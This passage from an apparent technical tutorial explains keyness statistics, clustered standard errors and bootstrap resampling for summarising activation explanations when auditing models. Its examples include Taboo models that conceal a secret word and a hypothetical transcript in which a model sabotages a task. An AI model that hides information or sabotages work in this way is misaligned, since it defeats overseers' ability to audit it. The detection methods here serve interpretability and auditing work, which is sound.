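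Statisticians call the imaginary text an informative Dirichlet prior. Its word frequencies come from a larger body of text, here Senate speeches on many topics, so a common word like "the" gets many imaginary occurrences and an obscure one gets almost none. This pulls each word's estimated difference between the parties towards zero, and it takes a good deal of real evidence to overcome that pull. The prior replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the Republican top 20 with forms of "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary".

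In the invented example, using 1,000 imaginary words with the same word frequencies as the two sets combined gives scores of 0.3 for "structure", 8.7 for "secret" and 7.5 for "Joseon". "Secret" now ranks first because the reference count for "Joseon" is only 4, and the score accounts for the uncertainty in such a small count.

But the formula doesn't account for how many activations a word comes from. If the verbalizer had written "Joseon" 80 times instead of 40 in the same nine explanations, the word would score 9.3 and return to first place. The size of the prior also affects the ranking. With 10,000 imaginary words, "Joseon" leads "secret" by 7.76 to 7.70, because some of the imaginary occurrences come from its own target count and make the reference count look more certain. Taking the prior's frequencies from the reference set alone puts "secret" ahead again, by 7.5 to 7.0. Monroe and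 colleagues acknowledge that their prior uses the data twice and suggest basing it on other text.

These are the scores of the three words when the analyst counts occurrences:

| Score from word counts | "structure" | "secret" | "Joseon" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $G^2$ | 0.08 | 70.5 | 118 |
| Log ratio | 0.03 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| %DIFF | 2% | 400% | 4,900% |
| Odds ratio | 1.02 | 5.01 | 50.1 |
| PMI | 0.03 | 1.58 | 2.45 |
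| Weighted log-odds, $\alpha_0=1{,}000$ | 0.3 | 8.7 | 7.5 |

### Significance or size

Corpus linguists have argued for years over whether keyness should measure the strength of the evidence for a difference in word frequency or the size of that difference. Gabrielatos and Marchi pointed out that textbooks define a keyword by its unusual frequency, while software ranked keywords by statistical significance. In most studies, researchers read only the top 100 words, so the ranking method determines which words they see.

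$G^2$ and %DIFF ranked keywords differently in two comparisons of British newspaper text. The larger one covered three broadsheets in 1993 (96 million words) and 2005 (156 million). Both scores ranked the same 4,356 keywords, but their top 100 lists shared only 3 words. The smaller one covered two sections of the *Guardian*, with one million and six million words, and the lists shared 38. In the larger comparison, "the" had the second-highest $G^2$, at 32,366, although its frequency differed by only 9.7%. "Serb" and "British" had similar $G^2$ scores, but their frequencies differed by 1,496.5% and 46.6% respectively.

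Gabrielatos and Marchi concluded that $G^2$ is the wrong measure of keyness and should be used only to filter out differences that could be due to chance. Hardie proposed the log ratio for the same reason.

Defenders of $G^2$ reply that the choice depends on the purpose. $G^2$ tends to find fairly common words that characterise a whole genre, while the odds ratio finds more specialised ones, and a reader may want either. Ranking words by strength of evidence also makes sense for someone looking for whatever stands out in a text, especially if they check how strong that evidence is. The newspaper comparison doesn't refute this, because it shows that the lists differ but not which is more useful.

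For explanations, effect size seems the better basis for sorting, because the analyst chooses how many explanations to sample, and sampling more raises $G^2$ without revealing anything new about the activations. A significance filter then removes some accidental words, though it wouldn't remove "Joseon", which is near the top on both measures. Evert finds that a filter hardly reduces the log ratio's bias towards rare words, because many rare words pass it.

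Evert's own proposal combines the two measures in one score, the conservative log ratio (LRC). It asks how large the log ratio is at the cautious end of its confidence interval. The calculation starts from the share of the word's occurrences that fall in the target set, $a/(a+b)$. If $[\pi^-,\pi^+]$ is an exact confidence interval for that share, the lower limit of the log ratio is

$$\text{LRC}^-=\log_2\frac{n_R\,\pi^-}{n_T\,(1-\pi^-)}$$

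The upper limit uses $\pi^+$ in the same way. If the interval includes 0, the word scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the limit closer to 0. The method also works for words that never occur in the reference set, without adding anything to the counts. Evert widens the intervals to allow for testing many words at once. Without that adjustment, a 95% interval gives "secret" a score of 1.8 and "Joseon" 4.2. The method is more conservative with small counts than a plain ratio, but with word counts it still ranks "Joseon" first.

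### Counting activations instead of words

Changing the unit of counting solves this problem more directly than changing the formula. Jesse Egbert and Douglas Biber proposed in 2019 that linguists should count how many texts contain a word and apply $G^2$ to those numbers. For explanations of many activations, the natural equivalent of a text is an activation, with all its explanations taken together. Here is the table for "secret":

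| | Target activations | Reference activations |
|---|---:|---:|
| With "secret" | 16 | 8 |
| Without "secret" | 4 | 92 |

The bottom row can no longer be left out, because activations without the word aren't always the overwhelming majority. Altogether 24 of the 120 activations have the word, so the expected counts are 4 and 20 in the top row and 16 and 80 in the bottom row. The full formula gives

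$$G^2=2\left(16\ln\tfrac{16}{4}+8\ln\tfrac{8}{20}+4\ln\tfrac{4}{16}+92\ln\tfrac{92}{80}\right)=44.3$$

"Joseon" appears for one activation in each set and scores 1.2. "Structure" appears for all of them and scores 0. The other scores also put "secret" first:

| Score from activation counts | "structure" | "secret" | "Joseon" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $G^2$ | 0 | 44.3 | 1.2 |
| Log ratio | 0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
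| Difference in share, percentage points | 0 | 72 | 4 |
| LRC, unadjusted 95% interval | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The log ratio separates "secret" from "Joseon" least clearly. One activation in 20 is five times the rate of one in 100, even though a single activation is almost no evidence of a pattern. The difference in share avoids this error because both shares are tiny, and the LRC avoids it because its interval is very wide.

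Counting explanations partly solves the problem. It gives $G^2$ values of 61.3 for "secret" and 26.4 for "Joseon", which is the right order, but the log ratio is still higher for "Joseon" (5.5) than for "secret" (2.3). This method also still counts nine explanations of the same activation nine times.

The right unit depends on what the summary describes. In a summary of the one activation that produced "Joseon", the word should rank first because nine of the ten explanations contain it.

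Ranking words by the number of activations they appear for can also hide a finding. If only one of 20 transcripts shows a model sabotaging a task, "sabotage" may appear for one activation and rank near the bottom. An analyst can print a second list of words that are frequent in the explanations of one activation and rare elsewhere, each labelled with its activation.

Another option is to compare each activation's explanations with the reference set separately, then count how many activations each word is key for. Mike Scott, who introduced keyword analysis to corpus linguistics, calls words that are key in many texts "key keywords". This method keeps some information about frequency, because a word counts only if it is unusually common in an activation's explanations. However, each activation needs enough explanations to make its comparison meaningful.

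### Frequency, association and dispersion

Gries (2025), in *Not just frequency*, argues that no single number can adequately measure keyness. A good keyword should be frequent in the target set, more strongly associated with it than with the reference set, and evenly spread over it. To show what can go wrong, he compares the learned writing in the Brown corpus, a classic collection of American English, with the rest of the corpus. The top 50 words by $G^2$ included "staining" and "bronchial", which occur 37 and 29 times in the whole corpus, each in a single file. "Joseon" is also unevenly spread.

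For association, he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions departs from another. Here it compares how a word's occurrences divide between the two sets with the sizes of the sets:

$$D=\frac{a}{a+b}\log_2\frac{a}{E_T}+\frac{b}{a+b}\log_2\frac{b}{E_R}$$

This gives 0.42 for "secret", 1.93 for "Joseon" and almost 0 for "structure". Wulff and Gries, in *CLLT ‘vs’ Corpora and IJCL*, remark that the formula closely resembles $G^2$. The relation to the two-cell version is exact:

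$$G^2=2\ln 2\,\cdot\,(a+b)\,\cdot\,D$$

$G^2$ is therefore a word's total frequency multiplied by its association, apart from a constant. A high $G^2$ can thus come from a common word with a weak association or a rare word with a strong one, which is Gries's complaint. "Secret" occurs nearly three times as often as "Joseon" in total, but its association is less than a quarter as strong, so its score is lower.

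The same divergence can measure dispersion. Let $v_i$ be the share of a word's occurrences that come from part $i$ of a set, and $s_i$ the share of the set's text in that part. Then

$$D_{\text{disp}}=\sum_i v_i\log_2\frac{v_i}{s_i}$$

A word spread perfectly evenly across the parts scores 0. "Joseon" appears in only one of 20 equally long parts, so it scores $\log_2 20$, or 4.3, the most uneven score possible in this set. Wulff and Gries convert such values to a scale from 0 (concentrated) to 1 (even) and subtract the reference value from the target value. With $e^{-D_{\text{disp}}}$ as the scale, "Joseon" gets about 0.01. "Secret" would get 0.70 if every activation that produced it did so equally often.

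Counting activations already gives the right order, but Wulff and Gries have several objections to Egbert and Biber's method. It doesn't account for text length, and it treats a text with one occurrence of a word like a text with fifty. They also object that the number of texts containing a word still depends heavily on the word's overall frequency, which explains 91% to 96% of the variation in that number in six widely used corpora.

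These objections seem weaker for explanations. The analyst can sample the same number of explanations for every activation, which removes much of the difference in length. Whether a word occurs once or fifty times partly reflects whether the verbalizer mentions something or keeps repeating it. The few words that don't follow the correlation with frequency, such as "Joseon", are the ones an analyst most needs to catch.

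Gries prefers to keep the three dimensions separate, and the results for learned writing support this. Association alone gave a perfect score to thousands of words, including "brucellosis" and "glycerolized", because they occurred nowhere else. Dispersion alone favoured general words such as "results", "such" and "may". A combined score produced a list with words like "distribution", "method" and "experimental", which in his own judgement is more useful than the list from $G^2$. Which list is more useful depends on the purpose. Students of academic English may well want "such" and "may", but in a keyword summary they would probably be background words.

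### Tests of the measures

Evert plotted each score as a map, with a word's frequency in one corpus on one axis and its frequency in the other corpus on the other. The maps show that $G^2$ favours frequent words and the log ratio favours rare ones. Evert also compared the top 250 words from four scores on a real dataset. The LRC list overlapped well with those from established measures, and its words were less common than those $G^2$ favours and less rare than those the log ratio favours.

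Evert takes this as support for the LRC as a good compromise. But the test had no independent list of correct keywords, so it shows that the score lies between the others, not that it finds better words. Evert recommends counting the documents that contain a word wherever suitable, because her earlier work with colleagues and a study by Egbert and Biber had independently found that keywords based on document counts were more robust.

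Sönning tested 32 measures on the task of finding verbs typical of academic writing, and judged the results against an independent, published list of academic vocabulary. He used research articles as the target texts and fiction as the reference, both from a large corpus of American English. He divided the texts into 100 subsets, each with about 260 articles and 260 works of fiction, and used every measure to rank the same 700 verbs in each subset.

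Of these verbs, 223 were on the published list. Coverage is the share of these 223 that appear in a measure's top 223. Reliability is how similar the measure's rankings were across the 100 subsets, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random ranking would have a coverage of about 0.32.

| Measure | Median coverage | Reliability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wilcoxon rank sum test | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Difference in the share of texts with the word | 0.75 | 0.92 |
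| $G^2$ on word counts | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Signed Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.30 | – |

The most popular measure did much worse than subtracting one percentage from another. The signed Kullback–Leibler divergence, a form of the association score that Gries uses, did no better than chance, which supports his warning against using association alone. The share of texts containing the word also performed better than more detailed measures of dispersion. Sönning suggests that recording only whether each text contains the word makes a measure less sensitive to small chance differences.

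The Wilcoxon test ranks all texts by how often they use the word and checks whether target texts tend to rank higher. Sönning recommends reporting the probability of superiority, which ranks words in the same order but is easier to interpret. It is the chance that a random target text uses the word at a higher rate than a random reference text, with ties counting as half. For "Joseon" in the invented example it is 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. For "secret" it is between 0.83 and 0.89, depending on how often the word is repeated in the activations that contain it.

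Sönning was surprised that differences performed better than ratios. One reason is that differences are larger for frequent words, and whoever compiled the published list had also considered frequency and spread. The comparison may therefore favour measures that mix several aspects of keyness. Monroe and colleagues had found that differences rank words like "the" and "to" highly, but Sönning's test included only verbs, so most such words could not appear.

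Sönning's results may not carry over fully to explanations. The research articles averaged about 5,000 words, while ten explanations of an activation may come to only 1,000, and Sönning calls for tests on shorter texts. His target also had hundreds of texts per subset. With only 20 target activations, each activation whose explanations contain a word adds five percentage points to that word's difference in share, so small gaps between words mean little.

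For a summary of many activations, the evidence favours sorting words by the difference between the two sets in the share of activations where they appear, and printing the log ratio beside it. The difference shows how widespread a word's excess use is, and the log ratio shows how unusual it is. If common words such as "structure" reach 100% in both sets, the analyst can instead compare the share of each activation's explanations that contain the word, averaged over activations. This still gives every activation equal weight.

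### The same correction inside a generator

An analyst makes all these corrections after the explanations exist. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues built a similar correction into MILAN, a program that writes descriptions of single neurons in image models (*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, 2022). They had noticed that people's descriptions were often accurate but generic. For example, the human description of a neuron that responded specifically to text on screens was just "text".

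MILAN represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the responsible regions marked. Let $E_i$ be this set of regions for neuron $i$, and $d$ a possible description. One model estimates $p(d\mid E_i)$, the probability that a person would describe these regions with $d$. Another estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use $d$ for any neuron at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

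$$\log p(d\mid E_i)-\log p(d)$$

A phrase that people would use for almost any neuron has a high $p(d)$, which lowers its score. Both models learned from about 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 neurons, so the background rate came from descriptions of other neurons, much as it could come from a reference set of other activations.

The plain formula failed in a familiar way. By penalising everything common, it also discouraged words like "the" and produced clumsy sentences. Hernandez and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty with a weight $\lambda$:

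$$\log p(d\mid E_i)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and applied the formula only to 50 candidates that were already likely given the images. To test the correction on each of four networks, they trained MILAN without that network's data and scored how close in meaning its descriptions of the network's neurons were to human ones. The correction raised the scores from 0.34 to 0.38, 0.31 to 0.37, 0.27 to 0.35 and 0.30 to 0.31. These gains are modest, but the test may undervalue specific descriptions because the human ones were sometimes generic. Even with the correction, MILAN still produced some vague descriptions, such as "similar color patterns".

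The same weight applies to single words, with $p(w\mid T)$ and $p(w)$ in place of the two probabilities. Setting $\lambda=0$ ranks words by raw frequency, and $\lambda=1$ ranks them by PMI. With the invented word counts, "structure" comes first for any $\lambda$ below about 0.47 and "Joseon" for any value above it, so "secret" never comes first. With activation counts, "secret" comes first for every value from about 0.14 to 1.1, including MILAN's 0.2. In this example, the choice of what to count matters more than how strongly the formula penalises common words.

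*MAMI* (2024) builds on MILAN's objective to write longer captions for neurons, and *CoSy* (2024), a framework for evaluating textual descriptions of neurons, describes MILAN among other methods. But the training objective for NLAs has no term for how common an explanation is across activations, so genre labels that help the reconstructor can remain after training.

In principle, an analyst could apply MILAN's correction to a trained NLA. A verbalizer assigns a probability to any text, so the analyst could compare an explanation's probability given the target activation with its average probability over many reference activations. This would score whole explanations, including their phrasing and negations, which a word count breaks up. It would also favour rare wording and odd false details, as PMI does for words, so the analyst would still need to check whether the same content recurs across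 samples.

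## How much the counts vary from sample to sample

If the auditor in the invented example started again with 20 new activations from the same kind of transcript, "secret" would probably not appear in exactly 48 of the 200 explanations. It might appear in 30 or 70. How much the count is likely to change depends on the number of independent observations, which can be far smaller than the number of explanations.

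### Words come in bursts

Word occurrences in a text are not independent, because one occurrence gives information about others. Church and Gale, in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, compared words that were equally common in 85,432 Associated Press stories from 1989. "Somewhat" and "boycott" each occurred just over 1,000 times. If those occurrences had been spread across the stories at random, few would have fallen in the same story, and each word would have appeared in about 1,005 stories. "Somewhat" appeared in 979, but "boycott" appeared in only 676. "Boycott" is what linguists call a bursty word. It is used repeatedly in stories about a boycott, while "somewhat" might appear once in almost any story.

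In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church measured how much one use of a word in a text raises the chance of another. About 0.6% of news stories mentioned Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, but about 75% of the stories that mentioned him once did so again. Two mentions in one story were therefore about 125 times as likely as they would be if mentions were independent. The effect depends more on the word itself than on its frequency. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common in 1990, but 27% of stories that used "Kennedy" in their first half used it again in their second half, compared with 5% for "except".

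The same check works on explanations if we compare two explanations of one activation instead of two halves of a story. In the invented example, 4.5% of the target explanations contain "Joseon", but when one explanation contains it, another explanation of the same activation has an eight in nine chance of containing it too. For a format word, the probability would barely rise, because the word is about equally likely for every activation. Burstiness is therefore a good sign in a keyword, and Church and Gale recommended using it that way. But it also means that the word's count comes from fewer independent observations than it seems to.

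Explanations resemble each other for several reasons:

- Explanations of one activation share everything that the activation contains. The verbalizer does draw each one separately, but always with the same probabilities.
- Neighbouring positions share nearly all the text before them.
- Positions far apart in one transcript still share its subject, its user and its prompt.

### Why significance tests find too much

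The log-likelihood and chi-squared tests assume that words are drawn independently. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, argues that this is always false because people choose words for a purpose. A test may not detect this in a small amount of text, but with enough text almost any difference will be statistically significant, even one that no linguist would care about. He compares this to testing whether buying cat food is related to buying shoe polish. A thousand shopping trips would show no connection, but a billion probably would, since both purchases might depend slightly on the weather or the day of the week.

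He tested the argument by randomly dividing 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two halves, so any difference between the halves was arbitrary. He then calculated each word's contribution to the chi-squared statistic. This contribution averages 0.5 when words are drawn independently, but it averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 even for the rarest group.

Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, accept Kilgarriff's criticism of the assumption but not his conclusion that such tests are rarely useful. They propose treating whole texts, rather than words, as the independent units. Their example is the name "Matilda" in 409 works of fiction, where male authors used it 408 times and female authors 169 times. The log-likelihood test gives a p-value below 0.0001, meaning that chance alone would almost never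 produce so large a difference. But all 408 uses by men come from a single text, and a test that resamples whole texts gives a p-value of 0.78.

To compare six tests more systematically, they took the first 2,000 words of each text and made 500 random splits, each with 200 texts in one group and 200 in another. There is no real difference between such groups, so a sound test should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% below 0.05, half below 0.5 and so on. They checked whether the p-values were spread this way separately for each of 3,302 words.

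| Test | Unit it treats as independent | Words whose p-values were not evenly spread |
|---|---|---:|
| Log-likelihood | Word | 65% |
| Chi-squared | Word | 57.6% |
| Inter-arrival time | Gap between uses of the word | 16.3% |
| Welch's t-test | Text | 4.8% |
| Wilcoxon rank sum | Text | 3.6% |
| Bootstrap | Text | 3.6% |

Each percentage is the share of words for which a test's p-values can't be trusted, not a false-positive rate. With the two word-based tests, the p-values were generally too low. Bestgen (2014), in *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*, also used resampling and found that the chi-squared test produces far too many significant results.

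Lijffijt and colleagues then assigned individual words, rather than whole texts, to the groups at random. The log-likelihood test gave p-values that were too low for only 3.9% of words, the same share as the t-test and the Wilcoxon test. So the test's arithmetic is sound, and the errors come from the way words cluster in texts. A stricter cut-off wouldn't fix them, because their size differs from word to word, which also changes the ranking.

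None of the tests did well on rare words. For words that occurred between 20 and 50 times, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test failed the check in nearly half of cases, and the bootstrap did best. Some of these failures may be harmless, because a rare word can produce only a few different p-values, which can't spread evenly. But most words in a set of explanations are at least this rare.

With few texts, the choice of unit can change the conclusion. Sönning gives a hypothetical case with ten target texts and ten reference texts of 2,000 words each, where a word occurs 130 times in the target texts and 22 times in the reference texts. Counting words gives a p-value below $10^{-15}$. Comparing the word's rate in each text with the Wilcoxon test gives 0.022, and recording only whether each text contains the word gives 0.155.

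*Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics* (Koplenig, 2019) revived the case against such tests, focusing on the assumptions needed to generalise from a corpus to a whole language. An analyst of explanations can meet the assumptions more easily than a linguist can, because software can draw activations at random from a known collection of transcripts. The results then apply to that collection, though not necessarily to any other.

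### Where the variation comes from

Suppose an analyst takes $N$ transcripts, $P$ positions from each and $K$ explanations of each position, and estimates the share of explanations that contain a word. If all the draws are random, the variance of that estimate has four parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\sigma^2_{\text{verbalizer}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{transcript}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{position}}}{NP}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sample}}}{NPK}$$

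Each kind of repetition reduces only some of them:

| Variation between | What averages it out |
|---|---|
| Explanations of one activation | More explanations, however the analyst gets them |
| Positions in one transcript | More positions or more transcripts |
| Transcripts | More transcripts |
| Verbalizer prompts and training runs | More prompts and more training runs |

This example uses invented values of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.11 for the last three variances in the formula and leaves out the verbalizer for now. With 20 transcripts, one position in each and ten explanations per position, the standard error is 6.4 percentage points. Sampling 100 explanations per position, ten times as many, reduces it only to 6.0. Keeping the total at 200 explanations but sampling one at each of ten positions per transcript reduces it to 4.7.

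The error from the verbalizer itself doesn't shrink with any of these. If the verbalizer is biased, more samples only bring the estimate closer to the biased value. A standard error computed from a single verbalizer doesn't include this error, so it describes how much the count would vary if the analyst repeated the work with the same verbalizer.

Few researchers have trained enough verbalizers to estimate the missing part. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained their specialised NLA twice, with different random seeds, and tested it on seven Taboo models during training. The average hit rate at positions before the user's message fluctuated between checkpoints. Every prompt gives the same activation at those positions, so adding prompts would not have made the average steadier. It covered only 14 observations, from seven models in two runs, so a change in any one of them moved it by about 7 points.

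### The design effect

Survey statisticians met the same problem when they interviewed several people in one household or village. They measure the resemblance within a cluster with the intra-cluster correlation, $\rho$. If a share $p$ of all explanations contain a word, and one explanation from a cluster does, then the chance that another from the same cluster does is

$$p+\rho\,(1-p)$$

At $\rho=0$ the first explanation gives no information about the second, and at $\rho=1$ they always agree. "Secret" appears in 24% of the invented target explanations. With $\rho=0.4$, if one explanation contains it, another explanation of the same activation has a 54% chance of containing it too.

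With $m$ explanations in each cluster, each one varies together with the $m-1$ others. This multiplies the variance of the estimated share by the *design effect*:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ten explanations per activation and $\rho=0.4$, the design effect is 4.6, so the 200 target explanations carry as much information as about 43 independent ones.

Sampling more explanations of each activation can't raise the equivalent number of independent explanations much. With 100 explanations of each activation, the 2,000 explanations would be equivalent to 49 independent ones, and unlimited sampling of the 20 activations would raise that only to $20/0.4$, or 50. Doubling the number of activations and keeping ten explanations of each would raise it to 87.

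Nobody seems to have published values of $\rho$ for words in NLA explanations, but there are comparable figures for tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for three benchmarks, first as if all questions were independent and then allowing for clusters:

| Benchmark | Cluster | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
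| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

With ten versions of each question, MGSM's figures imply a design effect of about 3.5 and a $\rho$ of about 0.28. The two reading tests show that $\rho$ can differ greatly even between similar tasks, so analysts should estimate it from their own data.

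Miller's method doesn't require estimating $\rho$ first. Let $x_{ic}$ be 1 if explanation $i$ in cluster $c$ contains the word and 0 if not, $\bar x$ the overall share and $n$ the number of explanations. For large samples, the clustered standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (x_{ic}-\bar x)\Big)^2}$$

The formula sums the deviations within each cluster before squaring. If explanations of one activation tend to err in the same direction, their deviations accumulate instead of cancelling out. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors from a table of results.

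Suppose that seven activations produced 9, 9, 7, 6, 4, 2 and 2 of the 48 explanations containing "secret", and nine more produced one each. The ordinary standard error is 3.0 percentage points and the clustered one is 6.4. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors in each direction, widens from 18–30% to 11–37%. For "Joseon", clustering raises the standard error from 1.5 points to 4.4, almost as large as the word's 4.5% share, so the interval includes zero. The $\rho$ for "Joseon" is about 0.9, and a format word's may be near 0, so no single design effect fits a whole keyword list.

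The reference set has its own sampling error. Suppose that the 50 reference explanations with "secret" come in near-equal numbers from eight activations. Their share of 5% then has a clustered standard error of 1.7 points. The difference between the sets is 19 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{6.4^2+1.7^2}\approx 6.6$$

That gives an interval of 6 to 32 points, so the excess is real by this measure, but its size is very uncertain. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20 target activations. Even an infinite reference set would reduce the standard error only to 6.4.

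A comparison between two models can be more precise if both read the same prompts. Some prompts make both models' explanations more likely to contain a word, and taking the difference prompt by prompt removes this shared variation. By Miller's formula, if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

### The cluster bootstrap

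A formula works for a simple share, but a keyword list also has log ratios and ranks, whose standard errors are harder to write down. The bootstrap estimates them by treating the sample as if it were the population and drawing new samples from it. Miller considers it unnecessary for average scores and accepts it for complicated measures like these. For explanations, the steps are:

1. List the 20 target activations, each with all its explanations.
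2. Draw 20 activations from the list at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will come up twice or more and others not at all. Whenever an activation comes up, take all ten of its explanations.
3. Do the same with the 100 reference activations.
4. Recount the words, recalculate the scores and rank the list again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times.
6. For each word, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its scores, and how often it made the top ten.

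The one activation that produced "Joseon" has a $(19/20)^{20}$, or about 36%, chance of being left out of a resample. "Joseon" then drops off the list, even though it ranks first by several scores in the original data. In about 26% of resamples, the activation is drawn at least twice, so the word's count at least doubles. The middle 95% of its shares range from 0 to 13.5%. "Secret" almost never drops off the list because it comes from 16 activations.

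Resampling the explanations one by one would understate how much the counts vary. A resample of 200 single explanations would miss all nine that contain "Joseon" only about once in 10,000 tries, so the word would seem almost certain to appear in a new sample. The analyst has to resample the largest units that are independent of each other. If the 20 activations came from five transcripts, those five would be the units, and a word from only one of them would be missing from 33% of resamples. The analyst doesn't need to resample positions or explanations within a transcript as well, because each transcript's total already includes their variation.

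For a comparison between two models on the same prompts, the analyst should resample prompts and keep both models' explanations of each one together.

A word that appears for none of the 20 activations will appear in none of the bootstrap resamples, even if it is fairly common elsewhere. With only five transcripts, the intervals also tend to be too narrow, because so few transcripts don't represent the full range well.

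### How many samples are enough

For a summary of one activation, the explanations are independent draws and the calculation is simple. If each explanation has a chance $p$ of containing a word, then $n$ explanations all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

A word that occurs in 5% of explanations has a 60% chance of being absent from a sample of ten. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a sample of 59 explanations, or 299 if the word occurs in 1% of explanations.

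The same formula limits what an analyst can conclude from a word's absence. If none of ten explanations contains "deception", its true share could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Mid-range shares are also imprecise with so few samples. If five of ten explanations contain a word, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 points takes about 96 explanations.

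These numbers are too optimistic for a summary of many activations. Suppose a word appears in every explanation of 5% of activations and nowhere else. Its overall share is again 5%, but a sample of 60 explanations, ten for each of six activations, would miss it 74% of the time.

Across Torrielli and colleagues' twelve Taboo models, the explanations mentioned the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. If positions were independent, the explanations at ten random positions would all omit the word 4% to 22% of the time. This would probably happen more often with ten neighbouring positions, because they share so much context.

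Background rates are also uncertain when they are estimated from few transcripts. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their any-of-50 rule to ordinary coding sessions, it marked 2 of 50 transcripts. An exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.5% to 14%, so their finding that ten evaluations exceeded 5% doesn't show that all ten exceeded the background. The rates of 16% and 26% on two of them are stronger evidence of a difference.

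Detecting a difference between two sets in how often a word appears takes more data than detecting the word itself. With ten explanations per activation, $\rho=0.4$ and a share of around 24%, an analyst would need about 130 activations in each set to have an 80% chance of finding a true difference of 10 percentage points with a single test at the 5% level. With 20 activations per set, only very large differences are likely to show up.

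### Dividing a fixed budget

If explanations were the only cost, the most precise design would take one explanation from each of as many activations as possible. But a new activation can be expensive, for example if the model first has to complete a long task. Let $c_a$ be the cost of a new activation and $c_s$ the cost of one explanation. For estimating a word's average share, the best number of explanations per activation is

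$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_a}{c_s}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

Sampling more explanations per activation makes sense when activations take a lot of work to obtain or when explanations of the same activation vary a lot. With $\rho=0.4$, the best number per activation is about one if obtaining an activation takes as much work as sampling an explanation, four if it takes ten times as much, and twelve if it takes a hundred times as much.

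The next table shows what two budgets would yield at $\rho=0.4$. The first allows 200 explanations, and activations don't count toward it. The second allows the equivalent of 400 explanations, with each activation counting as ten. "Worth" is the equivalent number of independent explanations.

| Explanations per activation | Activations, if free | Worth | Activations, if costly | Worth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
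| 1 | 200 | 200 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 100 | 143 | 33 | 47 |
| 4 | 50 | 91 | 28 | 51 |
| 10 | 20 | 43 | 20 | 43 |
| 20 | 10 | 23 | 13 | 30 |

When activations are hard to obtain, two to ten explanations per activation work about equally well, so a rough guess at $\rho$ is enough. When activations take no effort to obtain, the hypothetical design of 20 activations with ten explanations each wastes more than three-quarters of its sampled explanations.

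It still helps to take at least two explanations of some activations, because with only one each, you can't tell how much of the variation comes from sampling. How many to take also depends on the purpose. Someone looking for a rare problem in a few transcripts may want many explanations of each suspicious position, even though this makes the overall average less precise for the same total number of explanations.

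Miller makes the same point about repeated answers to test questions. In his example, the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. No amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions the test includes.

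### Temperature and variety

At temperature 0, repeated counts hardly vary, but a word that would have appeared in 30% of an activation's explanations at a higher temperature appears in all of them or in none. Lowering the temperature this far turns variation between samples into variation between activations, which further sampling of the same activations can't remove. In terms of the design effect, $\rho$ rises to 1, so ten explanations of an activation give no more information than one.

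Miller gives an example in which lowering the temperature triples the variance between questions. The questions are true-or-false, and the model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, the variance is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly if its chance was above one-half and always incorrectly if it was below, so the variance rises to 1/4. In another of his examples, the average score also changes, from 67% to 75%. He advises against lowering the temperature unless the researcher wants to study the model at the lower setting.

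Published hit rates are therefore hard to compare across temperatures. Blasi Núñez and colleagues sampled four explanations at temperature 0.7 in their main experiments, but only one at temperature 0 when evaluating their retrained NLAs. A word that appears occasionally in the NLA's explanations can count as a hit in the first setting but not in the second. For the same reason, the target and reference sets need to be sampled at the same temperature.

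Training can also change how varied the explanations are. When the same team trained the Qwen2.5-7B NLA with a reward for naming secret words, it named them far more often but used general vocabulary about concealment less often. On models left out of training, the hit rate for that vocabulary fell by an average of 9.0 percentage points across positions and by 56.4 points at one position. The researchers suggest that rewarding the secret word drew explanations away from describing the concealment. But for Gemma 3 12B, both kinds of words became more common, by 4.2 and 9.4 points, so the reward doesn't always narrow what an NLA mentions.

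That experiment measured which words appeared, not how much repeated explanations of one activation differ. An analyst can measure this by checking how often a word from one explanation recurs in another of the same activation. If nearly all the words recur, more sampling will mostly produce copies. Raising the temperature might not help much, since Sun and colleagues found that a classifier could hardly tell which temperature had produced a chatbot's answer. A higher temperature also changes the probabilities being estimated. Explaining new activations avoids both the copies and the change in probabilities.

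## Setting a cut-off and checking false positives

The interval of 6 to 32 percentage points for "secret" covers only that word. A keyword summary compares every word in the explanations, and with enough words, some will differ between the two sets by chance. Suppose the invented explanations contain 3,000 different words and the target and reference activations don't differ. Testing each word at the 5% level would produce about 150 keywords. The ten with the highest scores would fill a summary, and a reader could probably find a theme in them.

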